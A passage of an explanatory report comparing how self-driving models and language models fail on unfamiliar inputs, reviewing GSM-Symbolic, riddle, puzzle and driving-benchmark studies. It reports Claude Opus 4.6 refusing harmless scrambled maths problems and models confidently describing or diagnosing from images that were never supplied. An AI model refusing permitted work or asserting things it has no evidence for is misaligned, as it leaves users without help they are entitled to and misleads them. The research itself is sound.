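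The strong models were also fairly good at ignoring distractions, and their scores fell by only about 4% on average. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% more slowly on these routes, which may reflect uncertainty that the pass-or-fail score doesn't capture. A model that keeps driving regardless of what is around it will also do well in this category, so a good score is only modest evidence that a model understands the scene.

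The size of the gaps depends partly on which familiar routes are used for comparison. Animal crossings are compared with pedestrian crossings, which are a close match. But the walls, the blocked roads and the pedestrians in the lane are compared with the same road with nothing special on it, so the drop in those classes reflects both unfamiliarity and the extra difficulty of having to respond. That extra difficulty accounts for part of the 53.6% fall in new behaviour, but the published scores don't show how much.

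A planner with hand-written rules receives true object positions, as PlanT 2.0 does, and its success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%. Nearly all the routes are therefore solvable for a system that knows where everything is. This result doesn't show that rules generalise better than learning, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the planner specifically to handle their new scenarios. They use it to check that new scenarios are solvable.

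CARLA's graphics and traffic are only partly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. They regard robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. The claim that it is necessary is debatable, since a model trained on real streets might fail in CARLA only because the simulator's images differ from its training data. The samples behind individual results are also small, with about six pairs per class (100 pairs across 17 classes) and five routes per wall score.

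The seven models are research systems that learned from a narrow set of simulated scenarios. Waymo's cars have far more driving data, a separate onboard check on the planned path and remote staff to consult, so they are unlikely to fail on half of all unusual roads. Fail2Drive is better evidence of what kinds of error occur than of how often they occur. The flooded road and school bus incidents show that a commercial system, even with these extra protections, can also detect what is in front of it and still choose the wrong action.

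## How language models fail on unfamiliar tasks, and which reported failures hold up

Researchers also run paired tests like Fail2Drive's on language models. They take a question that a model usually answers correctly, change it in a way that should not matter, and ask again. If the score drops sharply, the model probably depended on something about the original wording. Since 2024, such tests have led to prominent claims that language models cannot reason. Some of these claims have weakened considerably when re-examined, while others hold up, but mostly for models that have since been replaced.

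### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known case involves GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic word problems. By 2024, leading models answered about 95% of its test questions correctly. But the questions had been public since 2021, so the models may have trained on them, a problem known as contamination.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They gave each variable a range and added conditions that kept the answers sensible, such as a whole number of toys. They then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. Each question's solution steps stay the same across versions. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples before each question and an instruction to think step by step.

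Two harder versions added one or two clauses that the solution has to use, such as a further discount on a phone call. Another version, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that looks relevant but does not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

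| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more useful clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

Changing the names and numbers barely affected GPT-4o's accuracy but lowered Gemma2-9B's by about eight points. Adding useful clauses sharply lowered the small models' accuracy, but the clauses also make the problems harder, so that column doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered the accuracy of every model in the table, and GPT-4o's fell by nearly a third.

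Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models do not reason logically but imitate solution steps from their training data. On this view, the models had learned to use every number in a problem, which usually works because school problems rarely contain a number that the solution doesn't need. Putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt barely changed the scores of several models, although some weaker models improved considerably.

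### Were the altered numbers really a problem?

A score on a 100-question test is fairly noisy. If a model's true accuracy is 88%, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or about 3.2 percentage points, so scores between roughly 82% and 94% would be unsurprising. Phi-3.5-mini's fall from 88.0% to 82.1% is therefore barely large enough to notice. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* applied a standard significance test to each of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse with new names and numbers, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no clear difference. Many of the small differences were declines, which gave weak evidence that accuracy fell overall.

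The new questions also seemed to contain larger numbers. In the template Mirzadeh and colleagues printed as an example, the original question had 62 toys and the new versions had between 100 and 500. Small models make more mistakes when adding larger numbers. ICLR Blogposts used a separate addition test to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that template right 86.6% of the time with a range closer to the original and 82.1% with the new range. This 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test, but it comes from a single template.

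Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and allowed each template its own level of difficulty, because the 50 versions of one template tend to be hard or easy together. They found a significant change in 8 of the 20 models. Twenty tests at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average, so eight is too many to attribute to chance, but most of the models showed no significant change. They also confirmed that the new questions contained systematically larger numbers, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had played down. Once they controlled for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

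They then varied the format of the worked examples to see what was going wrong in those eight models. When phi-2 wrote a short program and left the calculation to Python, its drop disappeared, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. Gemma-2b did better when the examples listed the known quantities under a heading, which suggests that it had been mixing up which number belonged to what. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the best remaining explanation was that they had learned patterns tied to the familiar wording, so the original hypothesis may well be right about these two.

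A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model is robust, because the comparison still depends on only 100 original questions. Długosz and colleagues also left out OpenAI's models and the irrelevant-clause test. Their results weaken the general claim about changed names and numbers but don't affect GPT-4o's 63.1%.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they rejected those assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever names it uses, so each changed question should be compared with its own original. This is reasonable where only names change, because the arithmetic gets no harder. Gemma2-9B sometimes failed renamed versions of questions it had answered correctly, but this shows only that the model is unreliable, not that it never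 reasons. People who can reason also make slips, though less often on problems this simple.

### Irrelevant clauses that may have been relevant

ICLR Blogposts found that all 25 models did significantly worse on the irrelevant-clause problems, so the statistical objections do not explain those results. The more serious objection is that some of the clauses may have been relevant.

A rerun in March 2026 tested this with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released its irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones in the style of the published examples. Across the 945 questions with usable clauses, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked each clause and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. On the questions with those 117 clauses, accuracy fell by zero to two percentage points, which is statistically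 indistinguishable from no drop.

In one clause that passed, Luis took three unpaid days off in February, but the question is about a later period. In one that failed, a review changed three of Qasim's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers. It is reasonable for a model to subtract three points from Qasim's total, but this counts as wrong because the answer key leaves his total unchanged.

The audit also has problems. A second auditor, Claude Opus, accepted 36% of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 accepted 12%, and the two often disagreed (kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The drop was close to zero with either auditor's selection, so the result does not depend on using the stricter one. But deciding whether a clause matters is the skill the test is meant to measure. If a language model removes every clause that seems relevant to it, the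 remaining questions may be the ones that language models find easy. Human judges would have made the result more convincing.

Some of the original errors also remain errors under a generous reading. In one published question, Liam buys school supplies at stated current prices, and the question asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. The kiwi question is less clear-cut. Small kiwis are still kiwis, but a reader might wonder why their size is mentioned at all.

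GPT-4o's fall from 94.9% to 63.1% therefore probably reflects both real mistakes and sensible answers to badly posed questions. Without the original clauses, nobody outside the original team can work out how much each contributed. The result is still a useful record of how 2024 models handled these questions, but it is weak evidence about current models.

### Alice's brother

A much simpler question has produced stronger evidence. If Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) changed only these two numbers, never going above seven. GPT-4 answered almost every trial correctly for one pair of numbers and almost none for another. With 60 trials per pair, the standard error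 is at most about 6.5 percentage points, so noise cannot explain the difference.

Across the four versions of the question, GPT-4o averaged 59% correct, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other models scored well below 40%, and some never gave a correct answer.

To check for simpler explanations, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the first sentence but asked how many girls there were in total. The answer was again M + 1, but the models did well and the large swings mostly disappeared. The models could therefore read the numbers, add one and work out that Alice was a girl, but they could not reliably apply these steps from the brother's point of view.

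Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out about a month after the puzzle was published. It solved the original almost perfectly but did badly on a closely related version, featuring both Alice and Bob, that had not yet been published. Nezhurina and colleagues reproduced this pattern by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle. Their result makes contamination a plausible explanation for Claude's high score but doesn't prove it.

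Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long solutions before answering, did better but were still uneven. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 got 59% right and o1-mini 53%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions got 0.3%, although it scored 94% on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on this and two harder versions, and their scores varied little between versions. OpenAI hasn't released their training data, so contamination might have helped them too.

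This evidence is better than GSM-Symbolic's because the changes are tiny, the questions are clear and the researchers repeated each one many times. Its main limitation is that it covers one small family of puzzles. The comparison includes no reasoning models newer than 2025, so it doesn't show whether current ones have the same weakness.

### Famous puzzles made easy

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles from the internet and edited each one slightly so that the answer became obvious. Most robustness tests instead keep a problem equally hard or make it harder.

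One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They cannot. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the other by two. Subtracting one and adding two have the same effect on the remainder after division by three, so each meeting changes all three remainders in the same way. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always differ. If every chameleon were the same colour, the other two counts would both be zero and would have equal remainders.

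The easy version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can now pair off and all turn maroon, so the answer is yes. Malek and colleagues also reworded 64 of the easy puzzles without changing their logic. In the reworded version of this puzzle, the chameleons became football fans who change teams.

| Model | Original, all 97 | Easy version, all 97 | Original, 64 puzzles | Easy version, 64 puzzles | Reworded easy version, 64 puzzles |
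|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model that Malek and colleagues tested did better on the reworded puzzles than on the easy versions that kept the familiar wording. The models could therefore often handle the logic, but made mistakes because the puzzles resembled famous ones. On 22 of the 97 easy puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer with almost the same solution as for the original puzzle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 20.

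A model might also assume that the user had mistyped a famous puzzle and answer the original instead. That can be a sensible guess in a chat, though a helpful reply would mention the assumption. Some replies in the study gave the original solution without noting any difference. The gap was smallest for o3, one of the newest models tested. On the 64 puzzles, o3 did slightly better on the easy versions than on the originals.

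Here familiarity itself caused the trouble, as it seems to have done when PlanT 2.0 swerved around a harmless mailbox in Fail2Drive.

Malek and colleagues also tested tasks that become longer without becoming much less familiar. When o1 had to choose which of four sets of values made a logical formula true, it was almost always right on short formulas. On the longest, with 16 variables, it was right 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. A drop like this is weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs because it can happen even if every step is familiar.

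### Scrambled text and typing errors

Newer models handle some very strange inputs much better than older ones. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) takes problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and disguises the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words, writing the text back and forth across a grid, or alternating its words with those of another problem. Each prompt explains the rule used, so the model has to recover the text and then solve the original problem.

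GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely kept their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception among the leading models because it refused to answer many of the disguised questions. The five open models, which ranged from a 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, did much worse. They had average accuracy drops of up to 54%, and their accuracy collapsed completely on some disguises.

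Claude's refusals count as wrong answers here. Refusing a harmless mathematics problem is a poor response, but it doesn't give the user a confident wrong answer. Safety training may have made the model wary of scrambled text because jailbreaks often use it, but Golikov and colleagues' results do not establish the cause. Some of the open models' losses may also come from the limit of 32,000 tokens per answer, since the researchers counted unfinished answers as failures.

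The open models also had trouble with ordinary text in an unusual arrangement. When Golikov and colleagues put several undisguised problems in one prompt and graded only the last, all five models did worse on it than when they got it alone. The researchers think the working for the earlier problems distracts the model.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested how GPT-4o handles a more everyday change, typing errors, on 100 GSM8K questions. On clean questions, the model scored 42% without writing out its steps and 90% with them. Typing errors lowered the score with steps to 70%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result also describes an older model.

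Experts can find weak points that random changes miss. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) edits olympiad problems in ways that keep the answer the same but exploit mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. In one case, gpt-oss-120b's success rate fell from 70% to 20%. Because these edits are adversarial, they show that a weakness exists but not how often ordinary users would run into it. Edits that depend on unstated assumptions can also make a question ambiguous, as some of the irrelevant clauses did.

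### Imaginary worlds

Some questions are unfamiliar because they describe a world that doesn't exist. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 such questions, for example what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. These questions have no single right answer. GPT-5.4 gave each reply two scores, one for whether its text supported each causal link and one for how well it covered a list of points that a good answer should include. The final score is the average of the two.

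GPT-5.5 did best with 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1%, and GLM-5.1 came last with 52.0%. Wang and colleagues report that replies often skipped steps or drifted from the imagined premise.

There is no matching set of questions about the real world, so these scores do not measure a generalization gap. A model might also get 65% for explaining why smartphones did catch on. The questions may not be very unfamiliar either, since Wang and colleagues adapted them from public websites such as Quora and Worldbuilding Stack Exchange. The judge is also closely related to the top-scoring model, which may have raised that model's score. The results suggest that current models leave gaps in long causal explanations, but they don't show that the imaginary premise causes those gaps.

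### Small models trained from scratch

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on an artificial task, so they knew what the training data contained. Chain of thought means writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer.

The models learned to transform short strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and another shifts the letters' positions within the string. For example, shifting ABCD by one position can give BCDA, and replacing each letter then gives OPQN. The models wrote out the intermediate string as their chain of thought. They were essentially perfect on the kinds of problem they had trained on, but almost always failed on new combinations of the operations. They also did badly when the strings were longer or shorter than in training.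 A little fine-tuning on the new kind of problem largely fixed the failure.

Artificial tasks can also separate different kinds of novelty. For example, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) used shortest-path problems in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* to vary the map and the route length independently.

The letter experiment shows that a model can write out neat steps without having learned a general procedure, but it is much weaker evidence about large models. Training on only a few combinations of two operations does little to teach a small model that operations can be combined freely. A large model's training data includes examples of people combining steps in arithmetic, programming, cooking and thousands of other activities, and reinforcement learning may have rewarded it for solving many kinds of problem. Finding out whether this broader training produces general procedures requires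 experiments on large models.

### Open problems that AI has solved

A recent result in mathematics would, if correct, be strong evidence that language models can succeed on unfamiliar tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it says shows the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, so multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers would take about n^2.25 operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, as Andreas Maier notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

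In December, Anthropic's Claude constructed a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces, as GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

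Contamination cannot explain these results as it might explain a high score on GSM8K, because there was no published solution to memorise. On matrix multiplication, a model that repeated the common expectation would have answered 2. Computer proof checkers also verified the central results, so the successes do not depend on lenient grading.

This refutes the claim that language models can only repeat solutions they have already seen. It also counts against the broader conclusion people drew from GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh and colleagues defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and a valid proof of an open problem seems to meet that definition. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *OMEGA* that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often relied on a narrow set of strategies and struggled with problems that needed a new way of thinking. That may have been true of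 those models, but it is no longer true of the best ones.

The new proofs surely recombine familiar techniques to some extent, as most proofs by human mathematicians do. But if "repeating familiar patterns" includes combining known steps into a proof that nobody had found before, then saying that models repeat familiar patterns doesn't imply that they will fail on new problems.

The proofs are much weaker evidence of reliability. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a valid proof on each independent attempt has more than a 99% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 attempts, and a proof checker can discard the failures. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets one answer and has no such checker. The systems that produced these proofs are also newer than the models in the robustness studies, so the proofs do not show whether the weaknesses found in those studies remain.

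A model could therefore prove a new theorem and still give the wrong answer to a slightly altered puzzle. The difference matters even more for driving, because a car that reaches a flooded road cannot make thousands of attempts and keep the best one.

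## Failure patterns that appear in both kinds of system

A useful way to compare language models and self-driving systems is by their failure signatures, which are repeatable links between a particular change of input and a particular kind of error. Two systems share a signature if the same kind of change produces the same kind of error in both. It isn't enough that both do badly in unusual situations, as when a robotaxi drives into floodwater and a chatbot gives the old answer to an altered puzzle, because any two systems will fail somewhere.

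This test is fairly demanding. It requires a case that the system handles well, a copy of that case with one change, and a prediction of what the system will then do wrong. The prediction must be as specific as "the car will treat the mailbox as a traffic cone", not just "the car will drive worse". Four patterns are plausible candidates.

| Pattern | Change to the input | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
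| A familiar template replaces the evidence | One detail of a familiar case changes, and so does the right output | The output that suited the original case |
| An irrelevant cue changes the output | A detail changes, but the right output stays the same | A different output |
| Confidence survives the loss of evidence | Information that the answer depends on disappears | A definite answer with no sign of doubt |
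| A practised action replaces stopping | No usual action is right any more | The usual action anyway |

Driving models that contain a language model allow the closest comparison, because researchers can give them almost the same tests as a chatbot. Some of these models answer questions about road scenes. Others, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), take in images and text and output movements. But these models may have inherited their weaknesses from the language model inside them, so the same error in a driving model that handles no text is stronger evidence of a shared pattern.

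### Familiar cases with one changed detail

Language models can look for a trick in a riddle that has been changed to remove it. In one old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick by changing the day he leaves to Monday. They altered 30 riddles in this way and put each question to nine models ten times. The models were right on 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions. About nine in ten of their errors on the altered versions came from looking for the missing trick.

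Fascendini and colleagues also gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. General confusion is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on altered riddles.

The 100 people in the study showed the opposite pattern, answering 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions correctly. But the researchers excluded answers to riddles that a participant already knew, so the people had no memorised solution to mislead them. Someone who already knew the horse riddle might also say "horse" too quickly. The models answered without extended reasoning, and the size of the drop varied a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually switched to the literal reading. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025)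 reports the same kind of error on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Prompting the 11 models in that study to use structured thinking helped but did not close the gap.

The closest driving parallel to the cowboy example comes from Fail2Drive, where PlanT 2.0 swerved because a mailbox stood where a roadworks cone normally would. In both cases, one element of a familiar arrangement had changed, and the model gave the response that suited the original. PlanT 2.0 does not process text, so the error did not come from training on internet text.

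Driving models that answer questions show a similar failure when the question contains "not". In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested six open VLMs with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. They derived the right answers by rule from existing image labels. Some questions were negated copies of others, which reversed the right answer. On the negated weather questions, five of the six models scored between 36.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives about 50%. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 73.4% on these but only 56.8% on negated questions about objects at junctions.

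The models seem to skip the word "not" only some of the time. A model that always skipped it would be wrong on the negated copy of a question whenever it had been right on the original. LLaVA-OneVision scored 78.3% on the ordinary weather questions, so it would have scored about 21.7% on the negated ones if it always skipped "not", but it scored 44.2%. If its accuracy was otherwise unchanged, it ignored the negation in roughly 60% of cases.

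A cruder template is to give the same answer to nearly every question. PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7% on the weather questions, but PaliGemma was about equally accurate whether the right answer was yes or no. SmolVLM got 85.8% of the "no" questions right but only 43.8% of the "yes" questions, so it would often fail to recommend a precaution that the driver needed. Moondream leaned toward "yes". It scored 80.2% on night scenes and 36.6% on clear daytime scenes, where headlights and low speeds are mostly unnecessary. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that all six models did better at night because "yes" is more often right there. That fits Moondream, but SmolVLM also improved at night despite its preference for "no", so this can't be the whole explanation.

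They also generated fog, rain and snow versions of clear scenes, and the models changed their answers for 29% of the pairs on average. This figure is hard to interpret because it counts changed answers without checking whether the change was right. Fog is a reason to change an answer about headlights, but not an answer about whether there is a traffic light. Moondream's 13% does look too low for a model that takes the weather into account.

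This pattern has good support in both kinds of system. The evidence is broader for language models, since the driving evidence comes from one kind of object, a mailbox, in one simulator.

### Changes that should make no difference

The opposite test changes something that shouldn't matter. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) tested two VLAs that follow written directions in the CARLA simulator. It replayed each route with the same weather, traffic and random seed and changed only the wording of the directions, with eight variants of each kind. The table gives the average driving score out of 100, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

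| Directions | Example | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, full routes | BEVDriver, full routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Proceed ahead and make a left turn." | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Reworded | "Just up ahead, take a left." | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Typing errors, capitals | "turm left at the junciton." | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Vague | "Make a turn up ahead." | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
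| Contradictory | "Ignore the navigation and turn right." | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

Typing errors lowered LMDrive's score by about 14 points on short routes, similar to GPT-4o's 20-point drop when researchers misspelled words in arithmetic problems. But typing errors barely changed BEVDriver's score on short routes, and LMDrive scored higher with typing errors than with clean text on the full routes.

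Typing errors in the instructions raised LMDrive's full-route score by 9 points in the first set of variants, but lowered it by 5 when Hamid and colleagues had GPT-4o write the variants. LMDrive already failed on most of the full routes, so a harmless change of wording can move it onto a different path, where it occasionally does better by chance. The published averages have no margins of error, so noise may account for some of these differences.

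Results on the yes-or-no tests were also mixed. In Gangisetty and colleagues' tests, the models answered reworded versions of the weather questions consistently 79% to 87% of the time. For questions about objects at junctions, consistency was only 55% to 61%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Both kinds of system can change their output when only the wording changes, but the direction of the change is hard to predict. This makes it a weaker signature than the riddles, where the wrong answer is known in advance. The mailbox case is more specific because a harmless object caused a particular swerve. The arithmetic error in which models subtracted the five small kiwis is also more specific.

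### Answers about pictures that aren't there

DriveBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how vision-language models (VLMs) answer driving questions when the image is damaged or missing. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues gave 12 VLMs 20,498 questions about road scenes, with normal images, 15 kinds of damaged image (from snow to a crashed camera) and completely black images. Most models did about as well on damaged images as on normal ones, while people did much worse on the damaged ones. The models were not using the images, so their steady scores are not evidence of robustness.

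The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about what another road user was doing, such as going ahead, turning left or turning right. People scored 93.3% with normal images, so the images generally contained the answer.

| Model | Normal image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0% | 50.0% |
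| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Four of the seven models lost almost nothing. The questions helped them by naming the camera and giving the object's position in the image. An object near the middle of the front camera's view is probably a vehicle in the same lane and probably going ahead.

The balance of answers helped too. In the dataset Xie and colleagues used to build DriveBench, "Going Ahead" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own next movement. They resampled the questions to balance the answers, but apparently not completely. LLaVA-1.5 consistently answered "Going Ahead" to the questions in the table and scored 50%, which implies that this was still the right answer about half the time. GPT-4o's 59% is only nine points above what a model would get by giving that answer every time.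 The result shows that the picture added nothing to GPT-4o's score, but also that the test gave little reward for using it.

The other three models' scores fell sharply. Phi-3 and the larger Qwen2-VL scored below the 33% expected from random guessing among three options, possibly because they often declined to choose. Declining would be the right response to a black image, so the two models with the lowest scores in the table may have behaved most sensibly. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether they declined or chose wrong answers.

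General-purpose models behave similarly outside driving. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 subject areas without attaching any image. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models they tested confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked for a diagnosis from missing medical images, it named an illness more often than it reported a normal result or pointed out that there was no image. Its diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma.

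Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six standard image benchmarks without the images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A text-only model can only do this if the questions contain much of the information needed to answer them, as they did in DriveBench.

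*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of questions across ten domains. This is weak evidence that the questions can be answered without images, because if five models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 76% of the time. The accuracy gain from seeing the image is more useful. It ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points depending on the domain, so image tests vary widely in how much they need the images.

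The match between the driving and general studies is more convincing because models in both could respond more cautiously, but usually did so only after the wording of the question drew attention to the problem. When Asadi and colleagues told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its score fell. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the damage in the question, for example by referring to a snowy day, most models' accuracy fell, and some replied that they could not determine the answer from the image.

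"Confident" here means only that the reply expressed no doubt, since neither study compared stated probabilities with results. Gangisetty and colleagues also tried blank images and got a mix of firm driving advice and inconsistent refusals. Their main text gives examples but no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how common each response was.

In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the camera image from the input to a VLA with 3 billion parameters. The model still received text about the car's current state and its previous three seconds of movement. On recorded drives, its predicted path was off by 0.333 metres on average, compared with 0.311 metres with the image. The error rose by only 7.1% because a car's recent movement is a good guide to where it will be a moment later.

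In closed-loop tests, removing the image lowered the safety score by 14.6%. In one run, a stationary car blocked the lane, and the model slowed down with the image but continued along its usual path without it. This is similar to a model describing a picture that isn't there. The average effect is less certain, because the model collided in 76.6% of runs even with the image, and shuffling blocks of the image raised its safety score by 8%, a change not much smaller than the 14.6% fall.

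Some driving models depend far more on their sensors. *AppleVLM* (2026) reports a closed-loop driving score of 59.2 for a model with camera, lidar, planning and language inputs. With language alone, the model scored 2.6 and completed about 3% of the route. Adding language to a driving model therefore doesn't automatically let it drive without sensors, although the score doesn't show whether the car stopped safely or crashed.

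This pattern is well established in VLMs that answer questions about roads or X-rays, but there is less evidence for it in models that steer vehicles.

### Carrying on when it would be better to stop

In simulation, research driving models crashed into walls and into obstacles that completely blocked the road, because they had never practised waiting. On a real road, a Waymo car slowed down for floodwater and then drove into it. The closest equivalent in a language model is probably when a user asks about a picture that didn't arrive. The model has practised answering, but it should point out that the picture is missing.

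A self-driving car at a blocked road and a chatbot asked about a missing picture are not a very close match. At the blocked road, visible evidence rules out every usual manoeuvre, whereas the missing picture leaves no evidence to consider. Chatbots, unlike driving systems, have also been trained to decline, and they sometimes do so too readily, as when Claude Opus 4.6 refused scrambled mathematics problems.

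ICR-Drive tested driving systems with vague directions such as "Make a turn up ahead," which doesn't say which way to turn. A sensible human driver would ask, but LMDrive tended to pick a plausible wrong turn with no visible sign of confusion. When GPT-4o wrote the vague directions, LMDrive's score on short routes fell from 70.4 to 36.6. BEVDriver's record of violations improved with vague directions, but only because it completed 62% of the route instead of 81% and so had less distance in which to commit them.

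However, LMDrive could not ask a question, and the driving score would have penalised it for stopping. A person under the same constraints might also pick a turn. Without a test that gives both systems a real option to stop, this pattern remains a loose resemblance. For a language model, researchers could use multiple-choice questions with no correct option and check whether it picks one anyway.

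### Information that goes missing and information that goes unused

Two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. A model that gives the wrong answer about a pedestrian may have failed to register the pedestrian, or it may have registered the pedestrian but failed to use that information. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*.

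They made sets of CARLA images that differed in only one respect, such as which of a truck's indicators was on. They asked five small VLMs, one of them in two versions, a simple question about each image and recorded the models' activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to recover the answer from those numbers. For a list of activations f, the probe computes w·f + b, where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the sign of the result indicates which of the two answers it chose.

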